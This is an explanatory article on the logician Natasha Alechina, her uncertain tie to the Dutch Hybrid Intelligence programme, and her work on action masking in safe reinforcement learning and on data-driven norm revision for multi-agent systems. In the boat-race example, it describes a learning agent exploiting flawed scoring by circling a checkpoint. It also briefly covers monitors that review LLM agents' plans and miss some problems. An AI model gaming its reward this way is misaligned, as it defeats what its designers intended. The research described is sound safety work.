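# Natasha Alechina and responsible AI in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence project

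## What is the Hybrid Intelligence project, and what is Alechina's place in it?

Hybrid Intelligence (HI) is a ten-year Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence that works with people instead of replacing them. The name also refers to the programme's subject, the combination of human and machine intelligence in teams. Six universities, including Utrecht, won a government grant of about 20 million euros for it in 2019. Natasha Alechina is a logician at Utrecht University who works on the safety of AI systems, in particular on rules for artificial agents and on responsibility when several agents act together. Her subjects overlap a good deal with the programme's, but there is little documentary evidence on whether she does any of this work for the programme.

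### Agents and norms

In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions in an environment. Several agents acting in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. The standard example is vehicles on a road. The designer of such a system wants an overall result, such as few crashes or low emissions, but does not control each agent directly and may not know how the agents work inside. Norms are one way to address this problem. A norm is a rule that requires or forbids certain actions, but that agents are able to break.

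A designer cannot always turn a goal directly into a rule. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, give the example of a traffic system meant to avoid collisions. No single driver can directly control whether a collision happens, so a ban on collisions would not work as a norm. Drivers can obey a speed limit, though, and a limit may prevent collisions if the data show that they happen at very high speeds. Some norms are obligations, which require a certain state or sequence of actions, and others are prohibitions, which forbid it. The system can enforce a norm by blocking the forbidden behaviour before it happens, which researchers call regimentation, or by imposing a sanction such as a fine after a violation. A badly designed norm may miss the goal, or reach it while restricting the agents more than necessary.

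### The programme

On 30 August 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) announced a Gravitation grant for the project. The Dutch government uses the Gravitation scheme to fund consortia of leading researchers, and that year's round provided about 113 million euros for six programmes, according to TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019). Reports of HI's share differ slightly, apparently because of rounding. The University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) gives nearly 20 million euros, Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* gives 19 million, and Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives 20 million from the education ministry over ten years.

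Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, was the main applicant and leads the programme. The other founding universities are the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* records that Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, which is probably why later accounts mention seven universities. Twente dates the programme from 2019 to 2029, while Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* gives 2020 to 2029. TU Delft reported a kick-off meeting on 2 December, presumably in 2019, and headquarters in a new building on the VU campus.

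The founders wanted AI that extends what people can do rather than replacing them. Catholijn Jonker of Delft and Leiden, one of the applicants, compared it to a sheepdog, which makes a shepherd better at herding. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, an undated set of slides, van Harmelen contrasts this aim with well-known forecasts of replacement, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2017 remark that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and Elon Musk's 2015 guess that cars would drive themselves in about three years.

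One of the programme's case studies illustrates the problem. Surgeons at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam bought a robotic microscope with a mechanical arm, voice recognition and instrument tracking. In 2020 the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called its possibilities endless, but by 2022 he was telling van Harmelen, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it." The microscope could not recognise the surgeon's plan or determine what it should do next. Vasilic asked whether HI could help build something better.

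VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* describes the consortium's four research lines, whose initials spell CARE. Collaborative HI is about agents that work in synergy with people, with each side aware of the other's strengths and limits. Adaptive HI deals with ongoing changes in the world and in a team's membership. Responsible HI, the line closest to Alechina's subjects, treats ethical and legal concerns as part of designing and operating a system. Explainable HI is about how people and agents can tell each other what is happening and what their goals are.

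Much of the work is experimental and small in scale. Van Harmelen's slides describe a 2022 study in which Ligthart and colleagues tested whether personalisation keeps children engaged after the novelty wears off. Forty-six children aged eight to ten each had five fifteen-minute conversations with an artificial partner over two months. In another 2022 study, Verma and Acar compared ways of training a software agent to cooperate in a game. Agents that received a human reward for cooperating did best, followed by agents that imitated human cooperation and then agents trained on the game score alone. The applied projects include lifestyle advice for people with diabetes. In VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, van Harmelen says that most existing apps try only to change the patient's behaviour, whereas the consortium wants a system that brings doctors,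 nurses and pharmacists into the conversation without adding to their workload.

Most of the money presumably goes to young researchers. Van Harmelen at first planned for more than 50 PhD students and postdocs over the ten years, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*. The slides, from about the fifth year, show a larger programme, with 30 in a first cohort (2020–2023), 20 in a second (2023–2026) and 25 more whom the universities were about to hire (2025–2028), alongside some 50 faculty. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) reported that the first PhD students had nearly finished by December 2023. The consortium also founded a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, held first in Amsterdam and then in Munich and Malmö.

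Recruitment has continued into 2026. *Chiara Natali* (Natali, 2026) introduces a new three-year postdoctoral project, shared between VU Amsterdam and Utrecht, on how to define and assess the "HI-ness" of a system. More than six years in, the consortium is evidently still working out how to tell whether a system counts as hybrid intelligence.

### Alechina's posts

According to Utrecht University's *Academic staff*, Alechina took a first degree in logic at Moscow State University and a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, then spent many years in Britain in the computer science departments of Birmingham and later Nottingham. The same biography describes her current research on several ways of making AI systems safe. She uses logic to specify rewards and constraints for systems that learn by trial and error, works out strategies for teams of robots and norms for multi-agent systems, and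 develops algorithms that verify quantitative properties of such systems. She also works on assigning responsibility in teams of human and AI agents, a topic that closely resembles the HI programme's own focus.

*Natasha Alechina*, an alumni record kept by the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, lists her as a doctoral student there from 1991 to 1995. It gives 31 October 2019 as the end of her post at Nottingham and the next day as the start of her post at Utrecht. This was two months after NWO announced the grant. The announcements of the award name van Harmelen, Jonker and several others, but not Alechina.

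Since 1 September 2023 she has also been professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open Universiteit, the Dutch distance-learning university. The university is neither one of the six founders of the Hybrid Intelligence consortium nor its later associate partner, so the chair does not link her to the consortium.

Alechina appears to hold both posts in 2026, though the evidence for the chair is weaker. Utrecht University still listed her as an associate professor in the spring, both in its staff biographies and on *People*, the list for its Intelligent Systems group. The evidence for the chair is the alumni record, which showed no end date in January 2026. Alumni can edit these records, so the entry may well be her own account, but it also links to the Open Universiteit's announcement of her appointment.

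### Her tie to the consortium

Working at a founding university is weak evidence of taking part. The consortium has about 50 faculty across seven universities. Alechina's department alone employs over 200 people, according to Utrecht University's vacancy text *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence*, so most of its staff must be outside the programme.

Utrecht University tends to mention when its researchers belong to the Hybrid Intelligence Center. For example, its staff biographies describe Pinar Yolum, a professor who studies trust and privacy in multi-agent systems, as a member. Alechina's biography, on the same page, does not mention membership, but this proves little because people choose different things to include in a short biography.

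Papers are a better place to look, because researchers normally credit the grant that paid for the work. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, credits the NWO Hybrid Intelligence Center. Two papers on norms that Alechina co-wrote that year, the norm synthesis paper that supplied the traffic example above and Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, have no funding acknowledgement between their conclusions and their references. These are only two of her more than one hundred papers, and a missing acknowledgement does not rule out a funder.

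Alechina does not appear as a member, supervisor or co-author of any Hybrid Intelligence project in these documents or in the project descriptions and vacancy texts discussed below. The consortium's own member list may still include her.

The closest connection on record is through Alechina's co-author Davide Dell'Anna, who is first author on both norm papers. He is now an assistant professor at Utrecht and describes himself as a member of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, but gives no date for his membership. In 2022 he was at TU Delft, a founding university, but the papers do not connect the research with the programme. He is now in Utrecht's Responsible AI group, while Alechina is in Intelligent Systems.

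### Projects and funders

Alechina has a documented part in the CAUSES project ("CAUSality in multi-agEnt Systems"). It is funded by NWO's Artificial Intelligence Responsible Use programme, which is separate from Gravitation and from the consortium's Responsible HI line. The project is easy to mistake for HI work because of its NWO funding, the programme's name and its subject, the consequences of decisions by people and artificial agents together. Utrecht University's *Research grant for responsible use of artificial intelligence* lists Mehdi Dastani, the professor at the top of the Intelligent Systems group's staff list, as lead applicant and Alechina as one of three co-applicants. The grant pays for two PhD positions.

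ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, co-funds the project and supplies data and guidance. In return, it is due to receive a prototype decision support system for tasks such as traffic control and scheduling. Utrecht University's project page, *CAUSality in multi-agEnt Systems*, lists one researcher, Francisco Simoes, and four academic supervisors, including Alechina. Sylvia Kerkhove, who is among the Intelligent Systems group's PhD students and postdocs, may hold the second position, but the project page does not list her, and Utrecht's staff list does not give projects or funders.

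Several HI projects at Utrecht deal with related themes. The longest-running was Annet Onnes's, on systems that monitor whether an AI system keeps to norms or protocols. It ran from September 2020 to September 2025 and was funded as a subproject of Hybrid Intelligence, according to Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*. Onnes worked on it with Dastani and Renooij, two of Alechina's colleagues in Intelligent Systems, as shown by their 2023 talk, *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*.

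The project closest to Alechina's work on norms studies justifications in human-AI teams. Utrecht University shares it with Delft and sought a PhD student for it in April 2025. The student is to build agents that learn their team's norms, adapt as those norms change, and can give or ask for a justification when a team member acts. Dell'Anna supervises the project.

A second vacancy from that spring, Utrecht University's *PhD Position on Causal Effects of Communication in MARL*, is closer to CAUSES. MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They often do better when they can message each other, and the project uses causal methods to find out what the messages change. According to Wang in *Dr. S. (Shihan) Wang*, Thomas Wessels now holds the position. Both vacancies fit the third cohort in van Harmelen's slides.

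It is unclear whether Alechina takes part in two further projects, because the descriptions of their aims and methods name no supervisors. Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, on the website of Silja Renooij, who is also in the Intelligent Systems group, describes joint work with Groningen. This project is explicitly part of the responsible line. The researchers build artificial data sets whose structure they know and test how much of that structure a learning system recovers, because a system can perform well with an unsound rationale. Utrecht University's *Causal insights* describes a project with Leiden on causal explanations of probabilistic models, intended for use in diabetes care.

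| Project | Programme or funder | Researcher | Supervisors | Is Alechina named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSES | NWO (Artificial Intelligence Responsible Use) and ProRail | Francisco Simoes | Thijs van Ommen, Mehdi Dastani, Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan | Yes, as co-applicant and supervisor |
| Monitoring and constraining adaptive systems | HI | Annet Onnes | Not stated | No |
| Justifications in human-AI teams | HI | Not stated | Davide Dell'Anna, Myrthe Tielman (Delft) | No |
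| Causal effects of communication | HI | Thomas Wessels | Shihan Wang, Sara Magliacane (University of Amsterdam), Mehdi Dastani | No |
| Aligning designed and learning systems | HI | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Causal insights | HI | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Defining and assessing "HI-ness" | HI | Chiara Natali | Not stated; Natali works with Ilaria Tiddi, Victor de Boer and Davide Dell'Anna | No |

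Dastani is the only person with a documented role in both CAUSES and the HI projects. He leads CAUSES and is the supervising professor for Wessels's PhD. Ideas about causation could easily pass between the two through him, and through a group whose members share many interests, without Alechina holding any position in the consortium.

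## What does "responsible" mean in the project, and what does it mean to Alechina?

In August 2020, a year after winning the grant, the consortium published *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which described the state of research on each of the four CARE lines and the questions the consortium wanted to answer. Three of the 26 authors, Frank Dignum, Henry Prakken and Linda van der Gaag, are listed under Utrecht University, and their biographies in the article also give them posts in Umeå, Groningen and Lugano respectively. Alechina is not an author, possibly because she had arrived in Utrecht only nine months earlier.

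### The consortium's questions

The section on Responsible HI starts from the complaint that people often cannot find out how current AI systems reach decisions, or dispute those decisions. Akata and colleagues divide the problem into ethical reasoning about systems, which people do, and ethical reasoning by the systems themselves.

Much of the reasoning about systems is legal. Proposals on liability for harm done by autonomous systems ranged from strict liability, under which manufacturers would pay even if they were not at fault, to compulsory certification. There were also "design for values" methods, in which designers find out what the people affected care about, including where they disagree, and build the system accordingly. The authors thought designers still lacked good ways to turn an abstract value such as privacy into a concrete design requirement.

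Ethical reasoning by machines was more controversial. Some researchers had tried to program a well-known moral theory directly, while others let users tell the system their norms and values as it ran. Legal reasoning was further along. Programs already applied tax and social benefit law on a large scale, but getting the necessary knowledge into them was slow. Most of this research also neglected interactions between agents. The authors pointed to work on norms in multi-agent systems as a way to prove that agents follow particular rules. This is Alechina's field, although they cite a 2001 paper by Virginia and Frank Dignum for it.

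Six research questions follow. Three are about "ethics in design", the process of building a system: how to bring ethical, legal and societal considerations into development, how to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour to prove its ethical "scope", and how to measure ethical performance and compare designed systems with learning ones. Two are about "ethics by design", meaning systems that themselves reason about the consequences of their actions: what concerns such systems raise, and what method would keep them aligned from design through to use. The last is which new computational techniques mixed teams of people and agents need.

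The question about verification is close to Alechina's work, but one listed under Adaptive HI is even closer. Akata and colleagues ask how learning systems can respect legal, ethical and safety constraints that people write down as explicit symbols, since a system that keeps learning after deployment may learn something unsafe.

### Alechina's position in 2024

Alechina gave her inaugural lecture at the Open Universiteit on 1 November 2024. According to the university, Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, was invited to speak at the symposium beforehand. In a preview of the lecture by Computable, a Dutch IT news site, Alechina's main point is that we do not know what learning-based systems have learned. In her view, robot vehicles had an unacceptable accident rate, self-flying aircraft could not yet replace human pilots, and language models make things up because they do not distinguish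 true from false. People can still check a model's output, for example by testing a generated treatment plan against medical guidelines. She argued for combining machine learning with symbolic methods, in which human programmers write the code, because symbolic methods are safer and easier to verify.

That June she had taught an online masterclass with Clara Maathuis, a colleague at the Open Universiteit who works on AI and cyber security. *Safe and Responsible AI*, the event page of the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, says that Alechina develops "correct-by-construction" AI systems, which are built to meet their requirements from the start. Alechina and Maathuis's joint slides, *Safe & Responsible AI*, have separate parts on responsible and safe AI. The responsible part covers human values, accountability, fairness and diversity, quotes Virginia Dignum several times, and uses the agenda's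 terms "ethics in design" and "ethics by design". The safe part defines safety as a system operating as intended and causing no unintended harm. The slides do not show who presented what, but judging by the two speakers' research, Maathuis probably prepared the responsible part and Alechina the safe part.

The part on safety is about whether anyone can make language models 100% reliable, so that they could fly planes or give medical advice. The answer on the slide is "NO", on the grounds that a language model is a summary of text with no notion of the real world.

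For learning systems more generally, the slides describe two approaches. One is to verify a network after training, by proving that every input in a certain set produces an output in another set. For example, every slightly altered version of a picture of a pig should still be classified as a pig. In 2024 the tools could do this only for "smallish" networks. One such network is TaxiNet, which has about 10,000 nodes and uses a camera on an aircraft's nose wheel to estimate how far the plane has strayed sideways from its track. Verification found noisy images for which TaxiNet could report a large deviation when there was none. The other approach is to constrain the learning so that the fault never arises.

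### Learning beside a cliff

The masterclass example of constrained learning is a grid with a cliff, where an agent has to get from a starting point to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so a route with twelve ordinary steps scores 88. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour scores best. It will probably learn to avoid the cliff, but only after falling off it, which is harmless in a simulation but unacceptable in a real car.

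Safe reinforcement learning prevents unsafe actions in three steps. First, the designer writes a logical formula that says what is safe. A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The automaton blocks unsafe actions before the agent tries them. Finally, a mathematical proof shows that whatever the agent learns will conform to the formula. In slides for a talk, *Pure Past Action Masking*, Alechina (2023) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The automaton should stop the car from driving on but leave it free to brake or turn.

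Other researchers had already built automata of this kind, known as shields. The designer of a shield writes a formula stating what must never happen, and a program uses a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to it. This can take a very long time, because the time needed grows double exponentially with the length of the formula. As a rough illustration, exponential growth turns 5 into 2 to the power 5, which is 32, while double exponential growth turns it into 2 to the power 32, which is more than four billion.

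Her group's cheaper method appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, have the designer write a separate condition for each action, in a logic that refers only to the present and the past. The agent can choose an action only when its condition is true. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank that must never run empty or overflow. To protect the valve, the controller must also leave it open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The condition for opening it is

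level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → Y close ∧ YY close)

where Y means "one second ago". The controller may open the valve if the tank holds at most 93 litres and if the valve, supposing it is closed now, was also closed one and two seconds ago. The number 93 follows from the physics. Water flows in at no more than 2 litres a second, so three seconds add at most 6 litres and the level stays at 99 or below. Similarly, the controller may close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres, since up to 3 may drain away before it can open again.

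A program can check these conditions using only the current facts and a note of which parts of each formula were true one step earlier, without storing the whole history. Varricchione and colleagues add these notes to what the learning agent sees, and prove that the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best safe policy in the original one. The agent never takes a forbidden action, during training or afterwards, and gives up only the reward it could not earn without breaking the rule. The size of the problem grows exponentially with the length of the formulas, rather than double exponentially. The proof assumes that at least one action is always allowed.

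They tested the method in two small simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or snack, but it cannot tell guests apart or remember whom it has served. They compared the masked agent with one that received extra reward for following the rules but could break them. Over ten runs of 4,000 rounds each, the agent with the extra reward committed a median of 164.5 violations. The masked agent, which could not commit any, also learned the task faster, probably because it had fewer actions to choose from.

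The second world is a boat race with a flaw in its scoring. A boat loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. An ordinary learning agent did this and made no net progress, scoring 0 out of a possible 100. The masked agent could move west, for instance, only if the last checkpoint it had passed was the eastern or southern one. It learned to complete laps correctly.

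The guarantee comes from the proof, and the experiments mainly show that agents can still learn with the guarantee in place. The experiments ran on a laptop, with one agent at a time and a short list of possible actions. The authors left teams of agents and continuous actions, such as steering, for later work. They do not credit a Hybrid Intelligence grant.

### Who writes the requirement?

For the consortium, responsibility starts with designers finding out what the members of a team and others affected by it value. The system must then keep respecting those values as the team changes. Alechina's research starts with a requirement that somebody has already stated, and provides a proof that the system will meet it. The two approaches complement each other, because the consortium's agenda includes the question of how to verify ethical behaviour but no method for doing it, while action masking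 is a method that needs someone to supply the rules.

In the 2024 paper, the designer writes those rules. For the party, the designer has decided that children get no alcohol and that everyone gets one drink. Few people would object to the first rule, but guests might well object to the second. A designer following the agenda would ask the guests, or let them change the rule during the party.

A proof also doesn't protect against a mistake in the requirement. Suppose water could flow into the tank at 3 litres a second instead of 2. The controller could then open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank would have 102 litres to hold three seconds later. It would overflow even though the controller had followed every rule, and the theorem would still be true. Mistaken facts can also cause failures. If the mask records a child as an adult, the robot can serve the child beer without breaking any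 rule. In the boat race, the designer made the original mistake by choosing points that did not express what the designer wanted. The mask corrects this with a second set of instructions, which could also be wrong.

A shield avoids some of these errors, because the designer only has to write that the tank's level stays between 0 and 100, and the program finds the thresholds. But the program relies on a model of the tank to find them, and that model also has to be correct.

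More recent work aims to reduce some of the designer's work. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) treats the mask as something for the system to learn. In civil engineering, for example, finding out whether a design change is permissible may take long simulations. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) uses 291 specifications to test whether coding agents can turn requirements in ordinary language into reliable checks. Both could make rules easier to write or discover, but people still have to decide what the rules should achieve. Alechina's own work on revising norms from data also starts from a goal that the designer already has.

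### Driverless cars and language models since 2024

The evidence on driverless cars now contradicts what Alechina said about accidents, at least for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles of driverless travel, and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The comparison involves some judgement, because the researchers had to decide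 from accounts of the robotaxis' crashes which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They limit their conclusion to the cars they studied.

Her other point, that we do not know what such systems have learned, has held up better. Waymo changed its software in 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the change had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had fully deployed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, though Waymo had reported no collisions. California then barred the cars from its freeways after three drove into closed construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 because cars had entered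 closed lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

A rule against entering a closed lane is easy to write, but a mask could enforce it only if the car recognised that the lane was closed. These cars may have failed to recognise that.

Alechina's view that language models cannot be fully reliable still looks right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one model reviews another's plans. The best results it cites are 100% precision and 90% recall, meaning the reviewer raised no false alarms but missed a tenth of the problems. This gives no formal guarantee, because a model that produces an unsafe plan may also produce arguments for it. Model checking, which examines every state a plan could lead to, can give a guarantee but becomes unmanageable for long plans. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, argued that verification alone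 cannot control general-purpose models, because their uses are too varied for any single standard of correctness. Developers also have to filter inputs and outputs, monitor the system and keep people involved.

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. These proofs support Alechina's proposal to check what a model produces, but they also make her description of a language model as a summary of text look dated.

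The requirement in this case is unusually clear, because a theorem has an exact statement and mathematicians can usually agree on what it says. Medical guidelines, Alechina's example, are much harder. Someone would first have to put them into a form a computer can check, and a treatment plan could satisfy all of them and still be wrong for the patient.

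## How can norms for agents be written precisely and learned from data?

Action masking suits designers who control the agent they are training. A road authority cannot install a mask in other people's vehicles, so it has to pursue goals like fewer crashes through norms that drivers can obey, such as speed limits. Alechina and her colleagues have studied how to state these norms precisely and how to improve them using records of what the agents did.

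### Preventing violations or punishing them

A transport company can install ticket barriers so that nobody gets in without a ticket, or it can fine passengers who travel without one. Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025) note in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* that controlling access may cost more at an open-air concert than at a metro station.

Prevention is hardest in an open system, where agents of unknown design come and go. It may also restrict agents more than the goal requires. Punishment leaves agents free to break a rule, so the designer has to detect violations, choose a suitable fine, and expect some agents to pay it and carry on.

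The same choice arises for AI agents that manage buildings. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats it as a decision about the system's architecture. Compliance software typically checks a building against regulations once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day would need continuous checks.

### Condition, prohibited state, deadline

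Alechina's two 2022 papers with Dell'Anna use conditional norms, which start to apply when a condition holds and lapse at a deadline. For example, one norm prohibits a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway (the condition) from driving faster than 70 km/h (the prohibited state) until it reaches the seventh kilometre (the deadline).

A trace is a sequence of states, and each state records which facts are true at that moment. Dell’Anna and colleagues, in their paper on complexity, define a violation exactly. A trace violates a conditional prohibition if it contains a state *i* and a state *j*, where *j* is the same as *i* or comes later, such that:

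- the condition is true in state *i*;
- the prohibited state is true in state *j*;
- the deadline is not true in any state strictly between them.

Violations after the first make no difference. Obligations work similarly. A trace violates an obligation if the deadline arrives and the required state has not occurred since the condition held.

The same paper gives an example in which heavy vehicles sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. Three facts describe each state: *p* means that the vehicle is on the street, *q* that it is a large goods vehicle, and *r* that it is going faster than 15 mph. The designer has five traces, labelled good or bad according to the objective of avoiding crashes.

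| Trace | States, in order | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck on the street, slow; the same again; truck off the street, slow | Good |
| 2 | Lighter vehicle off the street, slow; on the street, fast; the same again | Good |
| 3 | Truck off the street, fast; the same again | Good |
| 4 | Truck on the street, slow; on the street, fast; off the street, slow | Bad |
| 5 | Truck on the street, slow; on the street, fast | Bad |

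This norm separates them:

(p ∧ q, P(p ∧ q ∧ r), ¬p)

Once a truck is on the street, it must not exceed 15 mph until it leaves. Traces 4 and 5 violate this norm because a truck is on the street in the first state and is there at more than 15 mph in the second. The other traces do not violate it, because the truck in trace 1 never speeds, the vehicle in trace 2 is not a truck, and the truck in trace 3 is somewhere else. Crashes are not part of the norm and are connected to it only through the labels.

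The paper also suggests a shorter version, (p ∧ q, P(r), ¬p), which fits the five traces equally well. But suppose a truck drives slowly down the street and is already speeding in the first state after leaving it. Under the definition above, it violates the shorter norm, because no state lies between the last one on the street and the first one off it, so the deadline cannot take effect before the truck speeds. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a slightly different definition, in which a violation also requires the deadline to be false in states *i* and *j*, so the truck would not violate the norm.

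### Why a perfect norm is hard to find

Sometimes no conditional norm, or set of them, fits the data. Suppose the only good trace is (s1, s2, s3) and the only bad one is (s1, s1, s2, s3), where the agent spends one extra step in the first state. The shorter trace violates every norm that the longer one violates, because repeating a state does not change which states occur or their order. For example, conditional norms could not stop vehicles from waiting too long at a junction unless the states recorded the waiting time.

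In other cases, no single norm fits the data but a set of several does. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a greeter who must welcome one kind of customer in one way and everyone else in another, which takes two obligations. If any set of norms fits the data, then a set with no more norms than there are bad traces also fits, since each bad trace needs only one norm to forbid it.

Even when a perfect norm exists, finding it may take a very long time. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed norm quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

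The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which is known to be NP-complete. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. The authors translate any such puzzle into a set of traces:

1. They introduce two special states, s and t. The bad trace (s, t), together with the good traces (s) and (t), forces s to be the condition and t to be the prohibited state.
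2. Each variable gets two states, u for "true" and v for "false". The good trace (s, v, u, t) would violate the norm unless u or v were a deadline. The bad trace (s, v, t, s, u, t) would not violate it if both were. Exactly one of them must therefore be a deadline, and this sets the variable to true or false.
3. Each clause becomes a good trace. "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes (s, u1, u2, v3, t), which complies only if one of the three middle states is a deadline, meaning that at least one part of the clause is true.

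Further good traces prevent the u and v states from acting as conditions or prohibited states. A norm that fits all the traces then gives a solution to the puzzle, and vice versa.

Designers often start with a rule that people already accept and want to change it as little as possible. One way to measure a change is to count the alternatives added to or removed from the rule. Keeping the change small is just as hard as the original problem, because the two problems are the same when the designer allows the largest possible change and any norm is acceptable. These results concern the worst case, so the data from a particular road may be much easier to work with.

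### Revising a norm with DDNR

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* presents Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), a method for finding a norm that is better than the current one, rather than a perfect one. It requires an existing prohibition and a set of traces labelled good or bad, but no knowledge of the objective or how the agents work.

The program first generates candidate norms. A weaker norm forbids less than the original, a stronger one forbids more, and an altered one may forbid less in some situations and more in others. To weaken a norm, the program can narrow the condition, narrow the prohibited state, or widen the deadline so that the norm lapses in more situations. To strengthen a norm, it makes the opposite changes. It narrows a part of the norm by adding a fact with "and", and widens it by adding one with "or". For instance, "in the second kilometre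 and a car" is narrower than "in the second kilometre".

The program takes the facts from the traces. To weaken a norm, it uses journeys that broke the norm, drawing on the states where the norm began to apply, the states that broke it and those in between. To strengthen a norm, it uses journeys that complied. To keep the number of combinations manageable, the search was limited to a few facts close to those in the existing norm, which gave at most 1,024 combinations for each part.

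The second step selects the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces a norm classifies correctly by forbidding bad ones and permitting good ones. With six good and six bad traces, a norm that permits five of the good ones and forbids four of the bad ones has an accuracy of 9/12, or 75%. A stricter norm that forbids all six bad ones, but also four good ones, scores 8/12, or 67%. DDNR would choose the first. A designer who thought one crash worse than several needless fines might prefer the second, and could replace accuracy with a measure that reflects this. If no candidate scores higher than the original norm, DDNR keeps the original.

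### The highway experiment

DDNR was tested on a simulated ten-kilometre stretch of highway with roughly equal numbers of cars and trucks. Each of the 100 simulations had 1,500 vehicles and a different, randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the drivers obeyed the norm, and the rest drove as fast as they could. A journey was labelled good if it took less than 450 seconds, which means averaging more than 80 km/h, and if the vehicle's CO2 emissions never reached 100 grams a second. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria.

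The original norms were mostly too weak. Nearly half of the journeys were bad, but only about 7% violated the norms, whose mean accuracy was 54%. Weakening the norms raised mean accuracy to only 56%, while strengthening them raised it to 75% and altering them raised it to 78%. The selection step was essential, because altered norms picked at random from the candidates averaged only 51% accuracy.

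Those figures come from the same journeys that DDNR had used to revise the norms. Two other tests used new journeys. In the first, DDNR revised each norm using three quarters of the journeys from a simulation, and the revised norm was tested on the rest. In the second, DDNR used all the journeys, and the revised norm was tested on a separate simulation with no norm in force.

| Test journeys | Mean accuracy, original norms | Mean accuracy, altered norms | Median, original | Median, altered |
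|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same simulation | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Simulation with no norm | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The first test is fairly easy, because the held-back journeys took place under the same norm and in the same traffic as the others. If the limit was 40 km/h, most drivers in both groups kept to 40. Without a norm, those drivers go as fast as their vehicles and the traffic allow, which changes their speeds and where jams form. A rule that separated good journeys from bad ones under the old limit may no longer do so. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the revised norms partly reflect peculiarities of the data used to revise them. The median hardly moved in the second test, so much of the gain in the mean came from a minority of norms that improved a lot.

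The experiment shows that DDNR can find rules that describe good journeys better than the existing ones do. Neither test shows what would happen if the authority adopted a revised norm, because drivers would adapt to it and traffic would change again. The simulation was not rerun with the revised norms in force, so the experiment does not establish that they would make journeys faster or cleaner.

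They also tried revising two norms together, one on speed and one on the distance between vehicles. Revising each separately raised their average accuracy from 50% to 74%, but left many journeys that one norm permitted and the other forbade. Revising them jointly reduced the number of such journeys and raised the score on a stricter measure, which considers both norms at once, from 47% to 68%.

### What limits the method

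DDNR treats the labels as correct, so its results depend on the person or program that supplies them. A single journey is easy to label when the objective concerns its duration, but harder when the objective concerns traffic jams, because a jam involves the whole road and perhaps no single driver caused it. The paper suggests that DDNR could cope with inconsistent labels by favouring norms that fit most of them, but does not test this.

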